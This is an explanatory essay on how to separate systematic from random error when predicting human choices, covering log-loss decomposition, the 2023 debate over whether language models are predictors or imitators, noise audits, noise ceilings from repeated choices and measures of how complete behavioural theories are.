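# Systematic and random error in predicting human choices

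## The prediction problem and the dispute over human error

Psychologists and economists distinguish systematic error, or bias, from random error, or noise. Systematic errors repeat. Someone may misspell the same word for years, and many people repeatedly underestimate how long their projects will take. Random errors do not repeat in this way. A typist occasionally hits the wrong key, and a bookkeeper who has added a hundred columns correctly gets the next one wrong for no reason anyone can find. A forecaster can learn to predict systematic errors from past cases, but can usually learn only how often random errors happen and how large they tend to be.

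A *predictor* is any system that assigns probabilities to what a person will do or say next. It can be a person, a formula that an economist fits to survey answers, or a language model, which is a program that gives probabilities to the next piece of a text. Every predictor that anyone can build is a bounded predictor, with limited data, memory and computing time, and the resources it uses on one part of a person's behaviour are not available for another. In April 2023, AI safety researchers argued about how much of these resources each kind of error deserves, disagreeing about what a language model has to learn to predict human text.

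### Scoring a predictor

A predictor takes a situation (a question, a chess position, the text so far) and assigns a probability q(y) to each output y that the person might produce. The usual penalty is the log loss, −log₂ q(y), where y is the output the person actually produces. The loss is one bit if the predictor gave that output a probability of one half, three bits if it gave one eighth, and infinite if it gave zero. Developers train language models by reducing the average of this loss, called the cross-entropy loss, over enormous amounts of text.

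Suppose that the person's outputs follow some true probabilities p(y). The average penalty then splits into two parts:

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p) = Σ p(y) log₂ [1/p(y)], is the expected loss that remains even for a predictor that has the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)], is the extra loss from predicting with q when the true probabilities are p. It is never negative, and is zero only when q matches p. The total expected loss is the sum of the two, an identity that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states as an average over situations. The entropy depends only on the task, so no predictor working from the same information can have a lower expected loss.

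Suppose a writer spells "definitely" as "definately" three times in four, and nothing in the surrounding text shows which spelling is coming. The entropy of the spelling is 0.81 bits per occurrence. Different predictors perform as follows.

| Probability given to "definately" | Expected log loss (bits) | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the true rate) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
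| 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

A predictor that has data only on the general population might give the misspelling a probability of 0.25. It misses a systematic error, which adds an average of 0.79 bits to its loss. A predictor that gives 0.99 captures the habit but treats it as almost certain. It does slightly worse, because it takes a penalty of 6.6 bits one time in four. A good forecast therefore includes the rate of the random variation, even when nobody can foresee the individual occurrences.

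Real text shows an observer only the sum of the two parts, human entropy and KL divergence. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that the text alone cannot separate them. It shows one next word in each place, and somebody has to ask people to learn how many other words they might have written there. Arora and Goyal illustrate KL divergence, the avoidable part, with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader has no doubt about who feared violence, so the human entropy on that question is zero. Language models of about 2016 split roughly evenly between councilmen and demonstrators. An even split gives a loss of one bit, all of which is KL divergence.

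For text as a whole, researchers estimate the floor by extrapolating from the losses of existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model in its comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638, so the floor would make up about 93 per cent of that model's loss. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from extrapolation, and it applies to a context of 512 bytes. A predictor with more of the text in view would face a lower floor. Writers usually have several good ways to continue a sentence, and their choice among them also adds entropy, so the floor is not mainly a measure of mistakes.

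### What an error departs from

Log loss depends only on the probability the predictor assigned to a person's output, so a correct answer adds as much loss as a wrong answer assigned the same probability. Predicting *errors* also requires a standard from which the person's output departs, and the standards in common use conflict with each other.

The simplest standard for judging error is the correct answer, such as the dictionary's spelling or the true sum. Another standard is the person's own aim. A novelist who writes "definately" in a character's letter makes an error by the dictionary's standard but does what she meant to do. Someone who means to reply to one colleague but replies to the whole office makes an error by his own aim, although no answer key exists. Economists often use a norm of rationality, by which a set of choices can be wrong even if no single choice is. For example,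 a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks the rule that preferences should be transitive.

Such norms are disputed. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared the judgments people make using mental shortcuts with those they would make if they fully used the information, and called the predictable differences biases. Researchers in a tradition that goes back to Herbert Simon object that nobody can do a complete analysis in many cases. They argue that a shortcut that beats chance may then be the best method available, and that calling it a bias holds people to a standard nobody could meet.

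The choice of standard determines which outputs are errors, but not which of them a predictor could have foreseen. If the writer in the example is trying to spell correctly, three in four of her spellings are errors, but if she is imitating a bad speller, the errors are the one in four she spells correctly. The predictor's probabilities and losses are the same under both standards. Systematic error is the part of the departures from a standard that a given predictor could foresee from the situation and from what it has learned about the person, and random error is the part it could not foresee.

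### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, opened the dispute on 8 April 2023. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, attacked the belief that a program which learns from human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models, of which GPT-4 was then the newest.)

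Yudkowsky argues that a text can be harder to predict than to write. He imagines a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives a product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Writing the list is easy, because it only takes multiplication. A predictor that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factorise it, which for large primes is beyond any known practical method. The same is true of lists of hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled code and is very hard to reverse, so a line that gives the code before the original text is easy to write but close to impossible to predict. Yudkowsky does not expect GPT to solve such lines, but uses them to show that predicting a text can make use of more intelligence than its author has. His less exotic examples are the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what the researchers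 observed, and prose that an author polished for days but a model has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps.

He then turns to mistakes. He argues that training rewards a model for predicting human error, which is different from imitating it. A person can make a mistake without any insight into it, but an outside mind needs a great deal of insight to predict which mistakes that person will make. If such a mind played the person on stage, it would reproduce the mistakes, but nobody should conclude that it is as error-prone as its character.

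His last example is a person who, asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines that a mind which has heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything the speaker has ever posted, gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. That is a log loss of 2.3 bits, which is remarkably low for a word that did not exist before. By any of the standards above, "mongo" is not an error, because the speaker had no right answer to miss. The example also bears on random error, because it shows random variation in a pure form.

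Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do. He also rejects the idea that a model first learns to be any person and then works out which person to be. People can predict how a piece of flint will chip without behaving like flint, and he thinks that identifying a speaker in such detail is most of the prediction task.

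Some of the examples support the point about error better than others. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on the post, observed that texts often give an outcome before the events that produced it, as when the record of a chess game gives the winner before the moves. He argued that when a record follows the order of causes, a predictor would not end up doing better than the process it learned from. The lists of primes and hashes reverse that order, since the product comes before its factors and the hash before the original text. Human slips mostly come after their causes, as when a writer gets confused and then writes the wrong word. They are hard to predict because the confusion does not appear on the page. The claim that predicting a slip takes more intelligence than making one therefore has to rest on these hidden causes, and the primes and hashes do little to support it.

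### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, answered Yudkowsky the next day. He agreed that training on human text does not limit models to human ability, but he rejected the inference from the difficulty of the task to how the models think.

Kulveit starts from the premise that brains are predictors too. They work partly to reduce their errors in predicting sensory input, and he holds that without limits on resources this task is as hard as predicting the internet. His example is a friend who worked on the particle-collision data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a job for which a human brain needs a predictive model of high-energy physics. Two days later, Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) extended the comparison in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, where people watch shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, and GPT sits in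 a second cave behind them and learns about the world by predicting their conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws nearly the same parallel from predictive coding, the theory that the brain adjusts its connections towards whatever would have best predicted the next sensation, and calls the analogy very close but not exact. Predictive coding is not established fact, so the premise is weaker than Kulveit's wording suggests. His argument needs only the more modest claim that people also face prediction tasks they could never complete.

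Kulveit concludes that we can learn very little about what a system will do from the best possible score on its task. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, and we don't learn much about their minds from the difficulty of the problem. He argues that the limits a predictor works under shape it, and he calls the real problem one of cognitive economy, meaning how to use a limited amount of computation to reduce prediction error the most. Reducing error takes a lot of computation. In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, making both a model and its training data ten times larger cuts the reducible part of the loss only by about half.

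He then applies this to errors, writing that his own mistakes are, with some simplification, of two types, systematic and random. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run steps like those that led the person to it, faults included. A mind that could foresee his particular random errors would be more like one that foresees lottery draws. The same goes for "mongo". A bounded mind, however clever, would devote little capacity to a passage presented as a list of random numbers, because recovering the process behind them would take far more capacity than it was worth. Kulveit thought the example harmful to clear thinking because it replaces a system that is moderately hard to understand with one that nobody can imagine.

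The two also disagree about whether the resulting predictor would resemble a person. Yudkowsky infers from the training task that a resemblance would be surprising. Kulveit says that limits and architecture can push the predictor towards either human-like thinking or a thoroughly alien method that gives the same outputs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* proposed an intermediate view, that one can predict a thing without simulating it, but the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more the predictor must contain something with the structure of a simulation. If that is right, a predictor could emulate a person to a greater or lesser degree.

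### Yudkowsky's answer, and a test of it

Yudkowsky answered that he had never compared GPT's task with every task one might ascribe to a brain. His claim, as recorded in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, was that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". The post was aimed at people who thought that imitating humans could not produce abilities beyond human ones. Kulveit replied that a task cannot be ranked against a kind of creature, only against another task at a stated level of performance. He argued that neither task then ranks above the other, because people cannot do GPT-4's task as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 could not do theirs as well as they do. He still agreed that the argument about the limits of imitation was wrong.

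Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had already published evidence on the narrower claim in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They had 60 people guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of web text and showed them the right answer after each guess. The participants got 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent, and even a model about a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice did not help much, since seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each ended between 26 and 32 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people for the relative likelihood of two candidate tokens so that they could estimate a human loss and compare it with the models' loss. People again did worse than small models.

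So being human is not enough, but the experiment is weak evidence about errors. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' advantage may come from their larger store of general knowledge. A model can predict better than people because it has seen more names, phrases and formats than any one reader, without any special grasp of how people make errors. Kulveit similarly argued in the exchange that GPT-4's task covers the writing of all humanity, which does not suit any single mind. He expected that a human who studied one particular person closely might predict that person better than a system built to serve millions.

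Yudkowsky's answer is about how the tasks compare and does not address Kulveit's division of errors. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the post has a similar gap, because its title describes what GPTs are but its argument covers only the task they are trained on. The same reviewer thought the debate had become academic by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and human feedback to the human text they trained models on. That is fair for the abilities of current models, but how to predict a person's mistakes with reasonable resources does not depend on how developers train chatbots.

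### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, had replied to Yudkowsky within the hour. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that in the limit it would think very differently from people. He also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *via* predicting it, a question that the training objective cannot settle.

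Christiano proposed comparing two ways for a model to forecast how a news story turns out. The model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the words of a person who reasons step by step about it. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copied human reasoning, which reaches true conclusions in the model for the same reason that it does in people. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, since a model also has tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack. He also thought AI would transform the world well before models came near the limit at which copying stops being useful, so the question would stay empirical. For human error, the question is whether a predictor reaches the wrong answer by going through the person's faulty steps or by some other calculation *about* the person.

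Another commenter asked why a task's difficulty should stop mattering just because current systems are far from perfect at it. Christiano answered with the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, and in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of the time has demonstrated nothing, since random play does as well, and its task was easy in the relevant sense.

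The encrypted message fixes the opponent's move, so the move has zero entropy for a player with unlimited computing power. If the opponent picks evenly, a player who cannot break the cipher can do no better than assign each move a probability of one third, for an expected log loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per round. All of that loss is KL divergence, which is reducible in principle, but no player with realistic computing power can reduce it. Entropy alone therefore does not set the limit for a bounded predictor, because some of what is random to it would take too much computation to predict.

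### The claims to test

Kulveit discussed error in a few sentences of a long comment and offered no evidence. His remarks contain three claims that can be checked.

The first assumption is that human errors divide into systematic and random ones, which Kulveit flagged as a simplification. Testing it requires measuring how much of people's error is consistent enough to predict, for instance by asking them the same question twice. Repeating the question also sets a noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach. The encrypted game suggests that which errors count as systematic may depend on the predictor's resources.

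He also claimed that emulation is often the simplest way to predict a systematic error, which allows for exceptions. For the writer who misspells "definitely", a count of past spellings is enough, and a model of her memory for spelling is unnecessary. Emulation seems more useful when one faulty procedure produces a different wrong answer to every new problem, because a list of past mistakes won't contain the next one. Whether it is then easier than the alternatives depends on how hard the procedure is to discover and run.

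Kulveit's comparison of noise with the lottery is about particular random errors, meaning individual slips at individual moments, and it is plausible for those. But a predictor still can't ignore noise, because the one that gave "definately" a probability of 0.99 lost 0.86 bits each time by ignoring it. It is still unclear how much detail about random error, beyond its rate and spread, is worth the data and computation needed to learn it.

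## Measuring how much of human error is systematic

### Splitting the error of a numerical judgement

When people estimate a number, their error splits exactly into a systematic part and a random part. Let t be the truth, x one estimate and m the average of all the estimates. Then

x − t = (m − t) + (x − m)

The term m − t is the bias, which is the same for every estimate. The term x − m is the distance between one estimate and the average. Squaring both sides gives

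(x − t)² = (m − t)² + 2(m − t)(x − m) + (x − m)²

Now average over all the estimates. The middle term disappears, because distances above the average cancel distances below it, and the last term becomes the variance. So

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the truth is 10 and five people estimate 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The average estimate is 8, so the bias is −2 and the squared bias is 4. The squared distances from 8 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 2. The squared errors against the truth are 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, which average 6, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The squared bias is the systematic part, so two-thirds of the mean squared error is systematic.

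In the same example, knowing the bias reduces prediction error. If the next person's estimate comes from the same distribution, a predictor who expects people to be right will predict 10 and have a mean squared error of 6. A predictor who has learned the bias will predict 8 and have a mean squared error of 2, the lowest possible for any single number.

Bias has to be calculated separately for each question, because someone who overestimates short distances and underestimates long ones may have no bias on average, even though every error is predictable. Squaring the bias on each question before averaging prevents positive and negative biases from cancelling.

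### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The variance of 2 in the example came from five different people. It would be the same if one person had given all five answers on different days, but the two situations are very different for a predictor. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe both kinds of variability in *Noise* and divide it into three types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* sets out. *Level noise* is variation between people's averages, as when some judges give longer sentences than others. *Pattern noise* is variation in how individuals respond to specific cases, as when an underwriter whose prices are ordinary overall charges far more than her colleagues for one type of client. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

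Suppose two underwriters each price two policies twice, a few weeks apart, with these results in thousands of dollars:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First underwriter | 12, 14 | 20, 22 |
| Second underwriter | 6, 8 | 18, 20 |

The average price is 10 for policy A and 20 for policy B, and the variance around those averages is 6. Level noise accounts for 4 of this, because one underwriter charges 2 more than the average overall and the other charges 2 less. Pattern noise accounts for 1, because the gap between the two underwriters is wider on policy A than on policy B. Occasion noise accounts for the remaining 1. A predictor who knows only the policy has an error variance of 6. Knowing how high or low each underwriter's prices are overall reduces it to 2, and also knowing how each underwriter prices each policy reduces it to 1.

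Level and pattern noise are therefore systematic for anyone who has the underwriter's record. Kahneman uses "noise" differently, to mean "the variability where you don't want it" (quoted in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*). That definition depends on what an organisation wants from its staff, and much of the noise it covers is predictable.

The book's best-known measurement comes from an insurance company. Kahneman described the design in a 2018 interview quoted in Thingfinder's *So that's noise and you find variability* (2018). The company wrote cases like those its specialists handled every day, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters put a price on each. (Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* dates the study to 2015 and counts 48 underwriters.) For two underwriters picked at random, the researchers divided the difference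 between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $7,500 and $12,500, for example, differ by 50 per cent of their average.

Executives at the company expected judgments to differ by about 10 per cent. Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* puts the actual difference at about 50 per cent, while strategy+business gives 55 per cent for underwriters and 43 per cent for claims adjusters. Criminal sentencing is about as variable. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

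Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote the book, calls this procedure a noise audit. He explained to McKinsey Quarterly that you give the same problem to many people and measure how much their answers differ. An audit is practical because nobody needs to know the right premium, but for the same reason it measures variance and leaves the bias unknown. The 48 underwriters could all be charging half of what they should without the audit revealing it. An audit also can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise if each underwriter prices each case only once, because that requires the same person to answer the same question again.

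### Asking the same question twice

For choices, the equivalent of variance is disagreement between a person's repeated answers. Suppose a question has two options and the person picks the favoured one with probability c each time. If the two answers are independent, they agree when both are the favoured option or both are the other one, so the rate of agreement is

a = c² + (1 − c)²

Solving for c gives

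c = ½ + ½√(2a − 1)

If answers agree 80 per cent of the time, c is (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.887. The most accurate predictor names the favoured option every time and is right 88.7 per cent of the time, which is the noise ceiling for accuracy. The corresponding floor for log loss is the entropy of an 88.7 to 11.3 split, or 0.51 bits per answer.

The ceiling is higher than the rate of agreement because a person's first answer is not always the option they favour. A predictor that repeats the first answer will be right 80 per cent of the time. To gain the other 8.7 points, it has to identify the favoured option on every question.

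With an answer key, we can use the same figures to work out how much of the error is systematic. Suppose a person answers 100 questions, each with a consistency of 88.7 per cent, and favours the right answer on 80 and the wrong answer on 20. We should expect about 9 errors on the first group, which are slips, and about 18 on the second. A predictor who knows which answers the person favours will foresee those 18, or two-thirds of all the errors.

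All of this assumes that the person is equally consistent on every question, which is unlikely. If the person is perfectly consistent on 60 per cent of the questions and picks between the two options at random on the rest, the answers still agree 80 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but the ceiling is only 80 per cent. With independent repeats, 80 per cent agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 80 to 88.7 per cent, and equal consistency gives the top of the range.

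Memory violates the assumption that a person's two answers are independent. A person whose true consistency is 75 per cent should give the same answer both times in 62.5 per cent of cases. If she remembers her first answer half the time and repeats it, agreement rises to about 81 per cent. The formula then gives a ceiling of about 90 per cent, although the best possible accuracy on her first answers is 75 per cent. A mood that lasts through the session has a similar effect.

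Learning usually has the opposite effect and lowers the agreement rate. A student who reliably gets a question wrong, reads the explanation and then reliably gets it right has an agreement rate of zero, although an informed predictor could have foreseen both answers. The formula has no solution when agreement is below one half, so in this case the researcher can tell that something is wrong. Less drastic learning lowers agreement without taking it below one half, so the researcher gets no warning.

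Fatigue makes the second answer less reliable than the first. If consistency falls from 95 to 75 per cent over a session, the formula gives about 84 per cent, which doesn't describe either the start or the end of the session accurately. Researchers can reduce these problems by spacing the repeats, mixing them with other questions and withholding feedback, but a longer gap also gives people more time to change their minds. A repeated-choice ceiling is therefore best read as an estimate for the particular procedure and interval used.

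### How complete a theory is

Where nobody answered twice, researchers can still use the answers that many people gave to the same question. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2022, use them to calculate what fraction of the predictable variation a theory captures. They call this its completeness:

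completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_irreducible)

Each E is an average prediction error on new data. E_naive is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random, and E_irreducible is the error of the best possible rule that uses the same information as the model. A model that predicts no better than the crude rule scores 0, and one that predicts as well as the best possible rule scores 1.

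The hard part is estimating the irreducible error. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, which has one row per question and predicts the average or most common answer that people gave to it. They split the data into ten parts, fill in the table from nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has had its turn. A lookup table assumes nothing about psychology, so with enough answers per question its error comes close to the minimum. It gave these results in three domains:

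| Task | Theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games, set A | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games, set B | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games, set C | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | Rabin (2002) | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
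| Imitating coin flips | Rabin and Vayanos (2010) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The lottery data come from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 gambles. The naive rule predicts that this payment will equal the gamble's expected value. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, allows for people treating gains and losses differently and misweighting probabilities. Its mean squared error is 68.43, and no rule using only the prizes and probabilities could get much below 65.58. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), put the theory's completeness at 95 per cent, using a slightly different formula for turning its values into money. The difference hardly matters, because the gap between the theory's error and the estimated minimum is smaller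 than the standard error of that minimum.

If we take expected value as the standard, the split into bias and variance applies to these figures directly. Of a mean squared departure of 103.81, the lookup table removes 38.23, so about 37 per cent is systematic for a predictor who knows only the gamble. The other 63 per cent includes stable differences between people. When the researchers sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the irreducible error on the other 45 was 55.45, against a naive error of 104.17. That raises the systematic share to about 47 per cent, though on a somewhat different test set. (Whether a dislike of risk should count as error at all is another matter.)

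In the games, each player chooses one of three actions without having seen the game before. Under the cognitive hierarchy model, some people choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of the simpler types. According to the 2019 draft, the model predicted the best reply to random play in all of these games. This prediction captures nearly all of the predictable behavior in set C, where one action is much better than the others against a random opponent. Set A contains games in which no action is always worse than another, and set B contains games in which the players could earn much more in total by choosing actions the model never predicts. The model makes fewer mistakes on set B than on set A, but play in set B is also more predictable, so the model's completeness is the same on both sets.

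For the third task, 471 people produced 21,975 strings of eight imaginary coin flips. They were to be paid only if a program could not tell that a human had made the strings. The problem is to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Both theories assume that people switch too often, as if a run of heads made tails due. Even the lookup table reduces the error only from 0.25 to 0.2441, or by 2.4 per cent, so these strings are almost entirely unpredictable. The theories' completeness is 10 and 14 per cent, meaning that they capture those shares of this small reduction. A table that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips captures 59 per cent of it. The theories' gains are about the size of their standard errors, so it would be unwise to rank one above the other, but the head-count table's gain is well above its standard error.

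A theory can also score high because it is flexible. One that could fit any pattern of answers would be complete on any dataset but rule nothing out, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness alongside a measure of how much a model excludes. The original completeness score uses a theory's best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores the theory over a whole distribution of parameters, which lowers the score if many of them fit badly. All these scores also depend on which questions the experimenter asked, as the games show.

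### Using a flexible model in place of noise-free data

A lookup table needs many answers to every question. The Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill, collected about forty million answers, but they are spread over millions of different dilemmas. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) replaces the table with a neural network, which can generalise from one dilemma to similar ones.

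Their reasoning starts from the usual way of improving a theory, which is to look at where it fits the data worst. Let y be the observed answer, f(x) the true average response to question x, and g(x) the theory's prediction. If y is f(x) plus noise with variance σ², then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The researcher wants to find the questions with a large f − g, where the theory itself is wrong. But in a very large dataset some questions will have extreme noise, and these will show the largest gaps between the theory and the raw answers. So Agrawal and colleagues train a flexible neural network to approximate f and compare the theory with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. Their method, which they call scientific regret minimisation, counts only avoidable errors against the theory. It works when the network's own errors add less to the comparison than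 the noise does. Since nobody can observe f, they assumed that this condition was met once the network predicted better than the theory.

The data were 15.2 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. The theory gave each kind of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. A softmax rule then turned the totals into choice probabilities, so that the higher-valued side is saved more often but not always. The theory had 22 parameters and the network had over 3,000.

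The theory's largest error against the raw data was on a dilemma in which 99.4 per cent of 649 people let four humans die to save a dog and three cats. The theory had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent of people chose to kill the humans, so Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the result was noise. They are probably right that the theory did not need changing here, but sampling noise cannot explain the result, because a sample of 649 would have a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points if the true rate were 17 per cent. Either the data for that dilemma are faulty or people really did respond to it differently, and a smooth model would hide both kinds of anomaly.

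The theory's largest disagreements with the network were more useful. Many were dilemmas where the car had to swerve to save a human crossing illegally, killing an animal crossing legally. Most people swerved, but the theory often predicted that they would not, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals whatever the circumstances, then others for age, sex and so on, and repeated the comparison. After four rounds, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's.

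They also give an upper bound of 80.4 per cent from a lookup table, but they tested the table on the same answers that had filled it. This inflates its accuracy, since the table is always right about a dilemma with only one answer. The highest accuracy possible with this information should therefore lie between 76.8 and 80.4 per cent. If random guessing at 50 per cent is the naive rule, the final theory is at least 88 per cent complete.

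To check that the patterns were not limited to this dataset, Agrawal and colleagues ran three new experiments with preregistered predictions. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog saved the human less often when the human was a criminal, and all 18 comparisons were significant. The second tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none. The third found that when it is unclear whether anyone is breaking the law, people give less benefit of the doubt to those they value less, and all eight of its predictions held. These subtle patterns appeared again with new participants, which is good evidence that the network had found systematic behaviour.

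### Small language models as estimates of the ceiling

Training a separate network for every experiment is a lot of work. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026), Oh and Gobet proposed using one small language model to estimate the noise ceiling for many experiments at once. They took fourteen existing models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each record describes in words what a participant saw, chose and learned, and the model predicts the next choice.

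Model size made little difference when predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments. The eight most comparable models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A model with 70 billion parameters, which Oh and Gobet reproduced from earlier work, had a loss of 0.524. Further training reduced the eight models' loss by 0.188 nats on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters reduced it by only 0.019. Oh and Gobet interpret the narrow range of losses as a sign that the models are close to the limit set by human inconsistency.

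The inference is plausible, but a loss of 0.509 is evidence only that the entropy of people's choices is no higher than that. It could be lower if all the models miss the same patterns, as Oh and Gobet admit. Their models all have the same basic architecture, they adjusted each one only through a small set of added parameters, and they say the training method may be what limits performance. More data was also still helping a little, with successive doublings improving the largest model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008 nats.

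A ceiling estimate also requires a model that uses the information people had. Oh and Gobet removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance remained. Without the instructions, 84 per cent of the advantage remained. Replacing the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with generic phrases pushed performance slightly below chance, and performance was worse still with past choices alone. These results count against critics' suspicion that such models mostly continue a participant's pattern of past choices. But a model that only lacked information should still be able to perform at chance, so part of the drop probably came from giving the models text unlike any they had trained on.

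The most serious limit appeared in 18 experiments from outside the collection, where the losses of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Larger models did clearly better, with no sign of a plateau. Only three of the fourteen models given the extra training did better than the best model without it. Oh and Gobet therefore trust the ceiling estimates only for the kinds of experiment that the models were trained on. Each participant in Psych-101 took part in just one experiment, so the data cannot show how much of the remaining variation comes from traits that a person carries from one task to another.

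## Why the same error can be random to one predictor and systematic to another

Someone who followed Oh and Gobet's participants from one task to the next could tell their stable traits from passing whims, which look the same in the existing records. How much of a person's error counts as random therefore depends on what the predictor knows and can compute.

### What the predictor knows

Suppose one writer in four always misspells "definitely" as "definately", and the other three always spell it correctly. For a predictor with no information about who is writing, the spelling has an entropy of 0.81 bits each time the word comes up. For a predictor that has the writer's identity and one earlier example of her spelling the word, the entropy is zero. The error is entirely random to the first predictor and entirely systematic to the second, although the writers behave the same way in both cases.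 An underwriter's pattern noise can likewise be random to one predictor and systematic to another.

Information about the circumstances of a choice can help a predictor as much as information about the person. If a radiologist makes most of her misreadings late in long shifts, a predictor with access to her shift schedule can anticipate some of her occasion noise.

### What the predictor can compute

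A predictor can have all the information it needs and still lack the computing power to use it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can reproduce every bit. But without the seed, no method that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length) can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

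A pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, so even a million-bit output has at most 128 bits of entropy. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every seed, find the right one from the early bits and predict the rest. A predictor with realistic computing power has a log loss of about one bit per bit of output.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, extend entropy to predictors with such limits. They start from a *predictive family* V, the set of models that a given predictor is able to use. Each model f takes some side information x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each outcome y. The family must also let the predictor ignore x if it wants to. The predictive V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the models in the family can reach:

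H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same minimum when the predictor has no side information. The *predictive V-information* from X to Y is the difference between the two, or how much the side information helps this predictor:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

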